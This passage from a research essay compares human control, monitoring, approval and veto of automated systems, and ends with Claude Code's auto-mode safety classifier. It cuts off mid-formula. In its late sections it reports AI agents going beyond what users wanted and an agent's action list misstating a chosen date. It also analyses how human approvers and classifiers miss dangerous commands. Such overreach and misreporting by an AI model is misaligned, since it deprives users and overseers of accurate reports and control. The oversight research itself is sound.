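The main evidence on the other side is Ephrath and Curry's *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (1977). Fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated airliner without being able to see the ground. They flew the whole approach by hand, controlled only the pitch or only the sideways steering by hand, or left everything to the autopilot. Ephrath and Curry also varied the wind. In some approaches the guidance failed and slowly led the aircraft off course.

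Pilots noticed a failure significantly faster when the autopilot was controlling the axis that failed. According to Gawron, they sometimes missed failures on an axis they were flying by hand, but never on an automated one.

The failures were subtle. In van den Eijkel's account, a sideways failure took the aircraft about 1.25 degrees off course in 100 seconds, and a vertical one about 0.35 degrees in 30 seconds. The fault was in the steering guidance, and the aircraft itself was working normally. The autopilot followed the bad guidance when it was steering, and when the pilot was steering, the same guidance appeared on the flight director, an overlay on the main display that shows which attitude to adopt.

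So the pilot at the controls followed the flight director, the aircraft responded to the controls, and the stick felt normal. Other instruments showed evidence of the fault. The bookkeeper could have the same problem when typing payments into the bank's website from a list that already contains a forged account number. Typing the number by hand would not reveal that it is wrong.

Ephrath and Curry also measured workload, which was lowest when the pilots monitored and highest when they flew by hand. Gawron's review reverses this result, but Ephrath and Curry's own summary is clear. In 1977, Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload from the effect of position and concluded that position mattered more. In an earlier paper, Ephrath had favoured the explanation that hand flying left pilots too little attention for spotting faults.

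If workload doesn't explain why position matters, the reason may be that hand flying determines where pilots look, however much attention they have left over. In *Experiments and a model of pilot system failure detection*, Kaderka (2014) recorded the eye movements of 12 pilots in a simulated landing on the Moon. When they switched from autopilot to manual control, they began to look at the instruments they needed for steering, but they didn't become faster at noticing faults on those instruments. In another of Kaderka's experiments, with 14 pilots, situation awareness fell with each additional axis that they flew by hand, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that control keeps people informed.

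### When control helps

Thomas Sheridan and William Rouse each proposed a rule that fits both sets of results. Sheridan published his in 1976, just before Ephrath and Curry's experiment was published. Under his rule, which Gawron quotes at length, people should control the system themselves if the visible error isn't enough to reveal a fault, or if moving the controls helps them work out what has changed. They should monitor if steering takes all their attention and leaves "little time for other displays which offer important failure cues". Rouse, who knew of the conflicting experiments when he wrote in 1981, thought that control helps if it provides cues to the failure and the workload is low enough for the person to use them, but otherwise only takes attention away.

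The condition about cues fits these experiments well, because a person holding the stick could feel the effects of the faults used by Young and by Wickens and Kessel, but not of those used by Ephrath and Curry.

The type of failure can greatly affect detection even when everyone is in the same position. In a 1968 experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots monitored an autopilot during simulated approaches. They missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped correcting, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft away. Without a warning light, they took about 16 seconds on average to notice the first kind of failure and 7 seconds to notice the second. If two laboratories use different faults, a difference this large could easily hide or reverse an effect of position.

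The evidence on workload is less consistent. Wickens and Kessel added a side task in which students used their other hand to keep an unstable marker centred. In an early version of the experiment, with three participants, the extra work increased the advantage of controlling. With five participants, it made no clear difference to that advantage. In the transfer experiment, with 18, it hurt the controllers more. These studies are small, so the contradictions may be noise.

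Another possibility is that people have more than one kind of attention, each with its own limit. Gawron reports a 1980 experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which mental arithmetic made people monitoring a system worse at detecting failures, while a second steering task made people controlling it worse. If so, the kind of attention a person has to spare matters as well as the amount. A bookkeeper who watches payments while answering emails is using the same kind of attention for both, and may do worse than someone who watches payments while filing paper.

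Gawron offers a simpler summary, that people catch faults better by monitoring than by controlling in complex tasks such as landing an aircraft, and better by controlling in simple tasks such as tracking a cursor. But the landing and tracking experiments differed in their faults as well as their complexity. Telling these explanations apart would require varying the fault while keeping the aircraft the same.

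### Twenty pilots, a failing engine and ice

*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology that put 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engined propeller aircraft. Each pilot met two gradual problems, once when flying by hand and once on autopilot. The researchers told the pilots that the study was testing the simulator's realism, asked them to talk as if to a co-pilot, and timed the first remark that something was wrong. They expected pilots to notice both problems sooner when flying by hand.

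In one case the left engine lost all its power over a minute. The aircraft tended to roll and turn, and a pilot flying by hand had to resist this. But the manifold pressure gauge also showed the loss, falling to its minimum within about 14 seconds. Under Rouse's rule, controlling should have little or no advantage over monitoring here, because the monitor has good evidence and time to look at it.

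Pilots needed almost the same time on average with the autopilot (20.4 seconds) as when flying by hand (20.75 seconds), but they tended to notice different signs first. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 first noticed the pressure gauge and five the falling airspeed. When flying by hand, 13 first noticed the aircraft's movements and seven the gauge.

Pilots had much less visible evidence of icing. Ice gradually made the control surface that keeps the nose down less effective, and no instrument showed this directly. Pilots flying by hand had to push or trim forward repeatedly. With the autopilot on, the only early sign was the control column moving slowly forward as the autopilot compensated. After 92 seconds the column reached its forward limit, and the aircraft stalled if the pilot had not intervened.

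Here pilots noticed the ice sooner when flying by hand, after an average of 69.8 seconds compared with 77.7 on autopilot. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). It probably understates the advantage of hand flying, because the stall alerted every pilot who hadn't yet noticed the ice, which capped the detection times. Eight of the 20 pilots noticed the ice only at the stall when on autopilot, compared with two when flying by hand.

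Those two pilots had the controls in their hands the whole time. The researchers think they had been pushing forward or trimming without realizing it. This is an inference from how the pilots flew, but it matches the old anecdote about people who adapt to a fault without detecting it. Other pilots used the controls to test their suspicions. They stopped trimming and let go of the column to see what the aircraft would do, which a passive monitor can't do without taking over.

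The rule therefore still holds, but it needs one amendment. Control helped pilots notice ice because the evidence came through the column, but they could also get that evidence by resting their hands on the column while the autopilot flew. Of the thirteen who did this, eleven noticed the ice before the stall, compared with one of the seven who kept their hands off. The median times were 69 seconds for those who touched the column and 92 seconds for those who didn't. This 23-second difference was larger than the average difference between monitoring and flying.

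The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may have been more careful in general. The effect also depends on the column moving with the autopilot, and van den Eijkel and colleagues note that newer aircraft increasingly lack such columns. Holding the column also wasn't enough when another cue was easier to find. During the engine failure on autopilot, 13 pilots had their hands on it, but none mentioned its movement as the first sign.

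Watching can have an advantage even with ice. One pilot told van den Eijkel that everything had been "hyper-stable" on autopilot, which made the forward movement of the column look odd. A pilot flying by hand constantly makes small corrections and may not notice one more.

The pilots also found it easier to notice a problem than to identify its cause. Only six suggested ice as a plausible cause. Others suspected a jammed control surface, a runaway trim motor, or cargo or passengers that had moved.

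### How far the results carry

The Delft study had only 20 participants and the others described here had fewer, so a difference of a few seconds in the engine failure scenario could have gone unnoticed. The Delft pilots were also flying an unfamiliar aircraft, and three recognised a problem when it recurred.

A bigger concern is that failures were common and people expected them. Wickens and Kessel's students met one about every 30 seconds, in runs of two and a half minutes. At Delft, six of the eight test flights contained a fault. No one had to stay alert through months of faultless automation, the situation where theories of vigilance and complacency predict that people monitoring a system will do worst.

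In *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, Marquez and Ramirez varied how often failures occurred. Ten pilots made simulated Moon landings both by hand and on autopilot. Five of them had a failure in three-quarters of their landings, and the other five in one-quarter. The pilots who had more failures were better at detecting and diagnosing them. Flying by hand rather than on autopilot made no significant difference at either frequency. This is mildly reassuring for comparisons between controlling and watching, but with five pilots per group the experiment could only have found a large effect, and a failure in one-quarter of landings is still far from rare.

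The kinds of fault tested limit what we can conclude about AI. In the experiments that favoured control, the fault was in the system that the person or the autopilot was steering, not in the autopilot's decisions. An AI agent's errors often lie in its own decisions, such as matching an invoice to the wrong order, and a person who does the matching will not make exactly the same errors. Comparing the two positions would then mean counting the mistakes that the person introduces as well as those they catch. Ephrath and Curry's faulty guidance is the closest of these cases to a bad decision by an AI system, and the monitors did better in that case.

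Office work also lacks a stick or a column, but the effort a task takes might provide a similar cue. The Delft pilots often noticed ice because they had to repeat the same correction. A bookkeeper who matches invoices personally might likewise notice that one supplier's orders have become oddly hard to find, which an approver who sees only the finished match would miss. None of these experiments tested whether people use such cues when they work with documents.

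## Experiments that vary how much of a task is automated

Most automated systems do part of a task and leave the rest to a person. The agent that pays suppliers could just collect invoices for the bookkeeper, or it could also match them to orders, recommend which ones to pay, or send the money. Since the early 1990s, researchers have compared such arrangements to find out whether people handle failures worse when the machine does more of the task. Many of these experiments measure how well people take over from a machine that has plainly stopped working, but fewer measure whether people notice a mistake made by a machine that is still working.

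### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from research on remotely controlled underwater vehicles (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*). At level 1 the person works unaided. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or recommends one. At level 5 it acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action, which is the contrast Baum and Laux draw. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in how much information it gives the person afterwards.

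The scale mainly covers decisions and actions, so it has no obvious place for an agent that reads and matches every invoice but decides nothing. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In medicine, for example, a system may draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run the pump that delivers the drug. A doctor might accept an automatic diagnosis but choose the treatment unaided.

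The term "degree of automation" combines levels and stages. One system has a higher degree than another if it does more within a stage, or if it also takes over a later stage. This definition lets researchers rank systems but not measure how far apart they are, and some pairs they can't rank at all. For example, an agent that analyses every invoice but gives no advice is neither clearly more nor clearly less automated than one that analyses a few invoices and recommends which of them to pay.

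### Carrying on without the machine

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris published an experiment in which people made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying rules. They varied how much of the decision people left to the system, and then made the system fail. After the failure, people who had left more to it took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness. Workload ratings didn't differ reliably, so being too busy is an unlikely explanation. The results fit the theory that people understand a decision less well if they only follow it passively.

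A later experiment, which Gawron describes, comes closer to isolating the effect of taking part in the diagnosis. In 2000, Kerstholt and Passenier gave 30 maritime studies students an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated ship's systems. One version made the diagnosis by itself, and the other required the students to enter readings from the affected systems. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic version took more incorrect actions. When the students later had to work without an aid, those who had entered readings tackled the problems in a more structured way.

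Endsley and Kiris measured how fast people made decisions once the expert system was gone, which is different from measuring whether they notice that its advice is wrong. If the payment agent goes offline on payday, a bookkeeper who has let it choose the payments may need longer to work out which ones are due, but might still be quick to spot a forged invoice while the agent is running.

### Planning, choosing and carrying out

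Endsley and Kaber divided a task more finely between person and machine to find out which parts a machine can safely take over. They described the experiment in 1997 (Kaber and Endsley) and more fully in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen, and earned rewards for eliminating them before they got there. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

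The experiment used its own ten levels of automation. Each level set whether the person, the computer or both handled each of four functions: monitoring, generating options, choosing between them and carrying out the choice. In two of the four ten-minute trials, control returned to the student three times without warning, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen to test the student's situation awareness.

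While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped them carry out their decisions. They missed the fewest boxes at two higher levels of automation, where the computer generated options alone or with them, and the most when they worked entirely by hand.

After the automation failed, students did best if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. Those who had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process took longest to recover, and then dealt with fewer boxes. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were concentrating on future boxes and lost track of what was happening at the time. Students lined up boxes at two levels of automation, and one of these, "batch processing", had been among the best while the automation was running. A bookkeeper who queues a week's payments for an agent on Monday could be similarly slow to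 take over if the agent stops on Wednesday.

Other researchers later ranked the ten levels of automation in this experiment by how much the computer did. The ranking had almost no correlation with how well students performed after a failure.

Students understood the state of the task better at the levels where the computer helped choose the strategy or chose it alone, including full automation, probably because they had more time to look around. But this situation awareness did not guarantee a quick recovery when the automation stopped, and people who had been less involved in carrying out the actions recovered worse.

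### Noticing failures while doing something else

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured detection directly. Forty people used a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

For some participants, the system's reliability (the share of malfunctions it caught) stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures than people with changing reliability. Some of them had a system with low reliability, so high reliability probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Changes in reliability may remind people to check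 the system.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. People tended not to monitor well when they also had other work to do.

According to Gawron, later work by Parasuraman and others compared manual and automated monitoring, again alongside tracking and fuel management. People who looked for engine malfunctions themselves detected 70% of them. When an automatic system did the monitoring, they detected less than 40% of the malfunctions it missed, and pilots detected less than 60%. In another experiment, people caught a smaller share of the system's failures when it was more reliable.

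This gap may arise partly because an automatic system handles most malfunctions itself, so the person has few to detect. Moray and Inagaki's objection that misses alone don't prove complacency applies here too, especially because people also had two other tasks.

As with Endsley's conundrum, the person's lower detection rate doesn't mean that more malfunctions go unnoticed overall. If a person working by hand catches 70% of malfunctions, and a person with an automatic system catches 40% of those the system misses, the person and system together catch more whenever the system catches more than half on its own.

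An earlier experiment also suggests that competing work is important. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen showed sixteen aircraft on two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. They also watched for missing altitude readings, but had nothing to do away from the screen. Half the students had a computer aid that pointed out matching altitudes. The researchers warned them that the aid would miss a few cases, and it missed two, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

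Students with the aid noticed 35 of the 40 cases it missed (88%), and students without it noticed 36 of the same 40 (90%), although Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aid to make students less alert. The aid delayed detection at first. Students with it took 28 seconds on average to notice the first case it missed, though a few very slow responses raised that average, while students without it took 14 seconds. By the end, the two groups took about the same time (26 seconds with the aid and 24 without), mainly because the students without it had slowed down.

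Each person saw only two failures, so the experiment would have missed a modest difference in detection. Its results are still more favourable to watching than those of the studies in which people had other tasks. If an employer asks the bookkeeper to watch the agent while answering the phone, the work resembles Parasuraman's setup more than Thackray and Touchstone's.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that it affects both novices and experts, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. Whether handing the task back to people for short periods cures it is a question for trials of remedies.

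### The lumberjack effect

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They asked whether more automation improves performance when the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Wickens calls this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, using Kendall's tau. A value of 1 means performance improved with every step up in automation, −1 means it got worse with every step, and 0 means no consistent direction.

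| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistently the experiments point in one direction, not how much worse people performed. A small experiment that missed a real effect counts as showing no effect. Performance after a breakdown fell as automation increased in five of the nine experiments, had almost no relationship to the amount of automation in three, and improved in one.

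Onnasch and colleagues' most influential claim is that automation harms performance after a breakdown more when it goes beyond analysing information and also helps to choose the action. In the six experiments where the higher degree of automation did this, the average correlation between degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 across all the experiments. They explain the difference by the "generation effect", a finding from memory research that people remember things better if they have produced them themselves. On this explanation, someone who chooses the actions keeps a better grasp of the situation and is readier to take over.

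The claim is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and Manzey worked on both, so the −0.90 comes from a single research group. Endsley and Kaber's experiment gives some support from outside that group, because the students who took part recovered best when they had been carrying out the actions themselves. But they lost little by leaving the choice to the computer, and they should have lost more if there were a sharp boundary at that stage.

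The meta-analysis also found no safe middle level of automation. Each increase seemed to bring some further benefits and some further drawbacks, whereas Endsley and Kiris had suggested that a moderate amount might give most of the benefits without the drawbacks.

The meta-analysis has no separate figure for error detection. Its "performance after a breakdown" means doing the task by hand when the automation has stopped completely. The closest figure is the −0.29 for situation awareness, which combines cases in which people overlooked a missing warning or followed bad advice with scores from questionnaires and from quizzes during frozen simulations.

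### The dispute over nuclear operators

Most of the people in these experiments were students doing tasks they had just learned. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and had no reliable effect in the other two. They concluded that there was little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. There was also little evidence against it, because only one of the four experiments, with air traffic controllers, had measured performance after a breakdown.

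Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported results from licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator. Eight crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three versions of a computerised procedure system that did progressively more of the work. In each scenario a valve failed to close. The degree of automation did not reliably affect the crews' workload or how well they handled the failure. Their measured situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

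In their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected that the valve had failed while the procedure system was working. They argued that to test the lumberjack effect, the procedure system itself should have disappeared or suggested a wrong step. Endsley later joined the dispute mostly on Wickens's side, but disagreed with him on this point and thought the valve failure was typical of many that operators face.

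The nuclear experiment tested whether an aid that works well makes people worse at dealing with a fault elsewhere, and found no sign that it does. For the bookkeeper, the equivalent question is whether using the agent makes them slower to deal with a payment that the bank has rejected. The result is much weaker evidence about whether the bookkeeper would notice the agent's own mistakes, such as matching an invoice to the wrong order.

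The measure of situation awareness is the weakest part of Jamieson and Skraaning's case. Operators rated how important various readings were, but as Wickens and colleagues noted, an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that the operators gave these ratings at the end of each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong.

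The small number of crews is also a problem. If eight crews each work under two conditions, an ordinary comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference between the conditions only if it is larger than one standard deviation of the individual crews' differences. A moderate harmful effect of automation could easily have gone undetected. Every crew also met a valve fault in all four conditions, so after the first one they probably expected another.

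Wickens and colleagues give more weight to the operators' own opinions. The operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems varied with the degree of automation as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these ratings because performance hadn't changed. Endsley sides with Wickens, though this is in some tension with Endsley's own evidence that people judge their awareness poorly. Although the operators felt a difference, their ratings can't establish that they would have missed a failure.

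The same experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether the crews were trading one kind of performance for another. An earlier experiment in France did measure it, and Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone rather than in crews, and they didn't have to use the procedure system.

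Jamieson and Skraaning also searched the records of a 2009 simulator study for moments when operators had lost track of the plant. Automation took the simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when something failed. Experts narrowed the records down to 17 probable cases, which Jamieson and Skraaning examined, concluding that performance had not dropped as expected. The level of automation was high throughout, so the search could not show whether the operators would have done better with less of it.

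Another explanation for the null results, offered by Endsley, is that the operators had no competing tasks. This would fit the results of Parasuraman and of Thackray and Touchstone. But Endsley and Kiris found their effect in an experiment with only one task, and the meta-analysis found no sign that additional tasks made a difference. Those two results mostly concern taking over after a breakdown, so competing work may mainly affect whether people notice a failure, and doing less of the task may mainly affect how well they cope afterwards.

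Much of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Jamieson and Skraaning think it lies with those who predict the lumberjack effect. Endsley replies that the effect is a matter of probability, so a few experiments that don't find it don't refute it, and points out that the small studies with professionals lean in the predicted direction. In the study of air traffic controllers, for example, performance tended to be worse with an unreliable aid than by hand (p = 0.14), though a trend that weak could easily be chance. Both sides' evidence from professionals is too thin to rule out either a considerable effect or none.

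### Whether "more automation" means anything in a real workplace

Jamieson and Skraaning raise the more basic objection that the degree of automation may not be a real property of complex work. They cite a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that several airlines had sorted their cockpit automation into levels and later abandoned the levels. Pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other systems in many ways, and these combinations can't all be ranked on a single scale from less to more automated.

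The degree of automation is also hard to classify in nuclear plants. For a 1998 study, experts had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by counting how often and for how long each automatic device was active, they could get almost any answer by changing the formula.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the stages and levels and argues that simplifying or extending the model would make it more useful to designers. The objection to them is serious for ranking whole workplaces, but less so for studying a single function. An employer can still ask what happens if the agent starts to choose the payments as well as match the invoices, with everything else unchanged. Endsley and Kaber's results support asking about specific functions, because which part of the work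 students kept affected their recovery more than how much they kept.

Newer experiments have not settled the dispute. At least one simulation of emergency procedures at a nuclear plant has found that a high level of automation reduced operators' workload but also their situation awareness, contrary to Jamieson and Skraaning's result. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues compared levels of automation again in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (2025), but concentrated on workload and trust. An operator may be relaxed and trusting because the system is good or because they have stopped checking it, and researchers can distinguish the two only by testing operators with a system that makes mistakes.

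## Experiments on approving each action or holding a veto

At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system waits for a person's approval before acting, which engineers call management by consent. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action, which they call management by exception.

Suppose that a person looks at a proposed action in time with probability a, and that someone who looks at a bad proposal recognises it with probability h. With a veto, the person stops a share a × h of the bad actions. With mandatory approval, every action waits until the person has looked, so they stop a share h. The gain from requiring approval is therefore

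h × (1 − a)

If the bookkeeper looks at 60% of payments in time and recognises half of the bad ones, a veto stops 30% of bad payments and mandatory approval stops 50%. If the bookkeeper recognises only one in ten, the figures are 6% and 10%. Approval therefore adds little if people can't recognise a bad proposal. The calculation assumes that the bookkeeper recognises the same share of bad payments when approval becomes mandatory, which is doubtful, because someone with a queue of requests may look at each one less carefully.

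### Pilots who approved the wrong thing

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well people recognise bad proposals that need their consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse or step in.

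There were two kinds of conflict, which Olson and Sarter (1999) had defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. For example, it might be an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect, by doing too much, too little or something different.

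Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

One explanation, from Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), is that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend not to scan all their instruments. They check the few indications that would confirm what they expect, so they can notice that an expected change is missing but easily overlook an unexpected one. On some aircraft, entering a new landing runway also deletes the altitude restrictions for the approach. A pilot who checks the runway finds it correct and has no reason to check the altitude restrictions. The bookkeeper could make the same mistake by approving a payment without noticing that the agent will also save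 the new account number for all future payments.

People can miss an error even when they look in the right place. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, perhaps because they saw little reason to question a clearance. But pilots with low trust in the automation also detected conflicts poorly, whereas the usual account of complacency would predict the opposite. Distrust may not help a pilot who doesn't know what the automation is about to do.

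The experiment shows that mandatory approval can fail even with trained professionals. It can't show whether the pilots would have done worse with a veto, because all of them had to approve each action. They also met a conflict in every descent, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Conflicts are far rarer on real flights, and research on rare targets suggests that pilots would miss a larger share of them there.

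### One operator and several drones

A person who supervises several machines has less time for each, so under a veto, more proposals may take effect before the person looks at them. If so, mandatory approval should have a larger advantage over a veto.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control. Participants used simulated drones to find targets. The researchers also varied the accuracy of the computer's advice, and wanted to know how many drones one person could control successfully. Participants performed clearly better with management by consent than with either of the other arrangements.

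This is the most direct support here for keeping a person in the loop. It also suggests that doing more of the work isn't always better, since operators did worse working by hand than when they approved each action. But mission performance depends on more than catching errors. An operator might do better by refusing bad advice, or by having more time to deal with targets.

A later experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had more mixed results. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), each operator supervised four highly autonomous simulated drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. The experiment compared four levels of computer support and two rates at which the plans changed. Management by exception, the highest level of support, gave the best results on several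 measures, but it also led drones to destroy friendly targets by mistake more often.

Both results make sense if the operators were often late. Most of the drones' waiting time arose because the operator didn't know they needed attention. With mandatory approval, an inattentive operator holds up good actions as well as bad ones. With a veto, the good actions go ahead, which improves most scores, but attacks on the wrong target go ahead too. The better arrangement then depends on how much harm a delay does compared with a wrong action. For example, a company that pays a supplier a day late might owe a little interest, but if it pays a criminal by mistake, it may never get the money back.

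The experiment is weak evidence against consent itself. The worst results came from an automation level that forecast when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan blame the display, which they say led operators to try to perfect the schedule for all four drones instead of dealing with the next few minutes. With a simpler display, the levels might have ranked differently.

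### A dangerous command among routine requests

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic changed the default way its programming agent, Claude Code, gets permission to run commands on the user's computer. Previously, the agent asked the user to approve commands before running them. In the new default, called auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier checks commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

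Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a large test of the old arrangement, in which users answer permission requests. Anthropic sells the product and wanted to reduce interruptions, so it had an interest in the result. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

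Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
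| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped on its own. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked but 5% of those it let through, so they were weakest where a second check would have been most useful.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is some evidence against the idea that approvers stay alert because each request prompts them to look. They have to respond to each request, but they can do so without reading it.

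Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% rates come from different people, not from the same people as they tired. Testers who click quickly may get through more requests and also read them less carefully, which would make the effect of repetition look larger than it is. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random.

The test also has no false alarm rate, so it can't separate sensitivity from the decision criterion. If early testers wrongly refused 3% of harmless commands, about the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests of any kind, their 17% hit rate would imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.9. If false alarms then fell to 0.5%, the later testers' 5% hit rate would imply nearly the same sensitivity, meaning that they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones about as well as before but had become much more reluctant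 to refuse anything. If false alarms stayed at 3%, sensitivity would have dropped to about 0.2, which is close to guessing. Making people more cautious might help in the first case but would mostly add false alarms in the second.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a destructive command, and they may not have known which files mattered. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. The test is good evidence that people can approve plainly dangerous commands very often, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how an engineer guarding their own company's database would perform.

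Anthropic describes the planted commands only as "clearly dangerous" and doesn't list them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a clearer idea of what the company considers dangerous. The classifier it describes has more than twenty default rules against actions such as deleting stored data in bulk, sending internal data outside the company, switching off logging, or skipping the safety checks on shared systems. If the planted commands were of these kinds, the test suited the classifier well.

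In an earlier test described in the same article, the classifier did slightly worse. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to go beyond what an employee wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. The sample also doesn't allow a fair comparison between the classifier and people, because Anthropic looked for actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

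In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, someone who tells the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the program's history. Users have an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant. The paid testers had little of this advantage because they weren't working on their own projects.

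The classifier has a different advantage: its input doesn't include the agent's explanations. It is given the user's messages and the commands themselves, so the agent's explanations can't lead it to treat a command as safe. When Anthropic also gave it those explanations and the output of the agent's tools, it did worse on the cases of overreach. Human approvers often read the agent's explanations and may believe them.

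In auto mode, the user no longer approves each command. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The user then sees few requests, and a larger share of them should be suspicious. That ought to make people more willing to refuse, but Anthropic's test doesn't measure whether it does. The test also has no group that watched the agent with only a veto, so it compares human approval with an automated check and can't show whether people catch more errors in the loop than on it.

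### Checking only at certain points

An approver could also check less often. In *When Should Users Check?* (2026, first released in October 2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues worked out when an agent should stop and ask the user to confirm its progress. They first watched eight people use commercial AI agents for jobs such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most looked at the final result first. If it seemed wrong, they went back through the agent's steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

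These eight people completed 40 tasks between them and failed to identify the error in five. Two of these were hotel bookings in which it was unclear whether the agent's choice was wrong. In the other three, all in a cooking game, people saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

The agents' own accounts could also mislead people. In one case, an agent's list of actions gave a start date of 4 July, but the screenshot showed that the agent had selected 9 July. Someone approving actions from the list alone would have approved the wrong date.

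Zhou and colleagues turned the pattern into a formula. Let i be the last step that the user has confirmed and j the step after which they will check next. The expected time to finish the task is then

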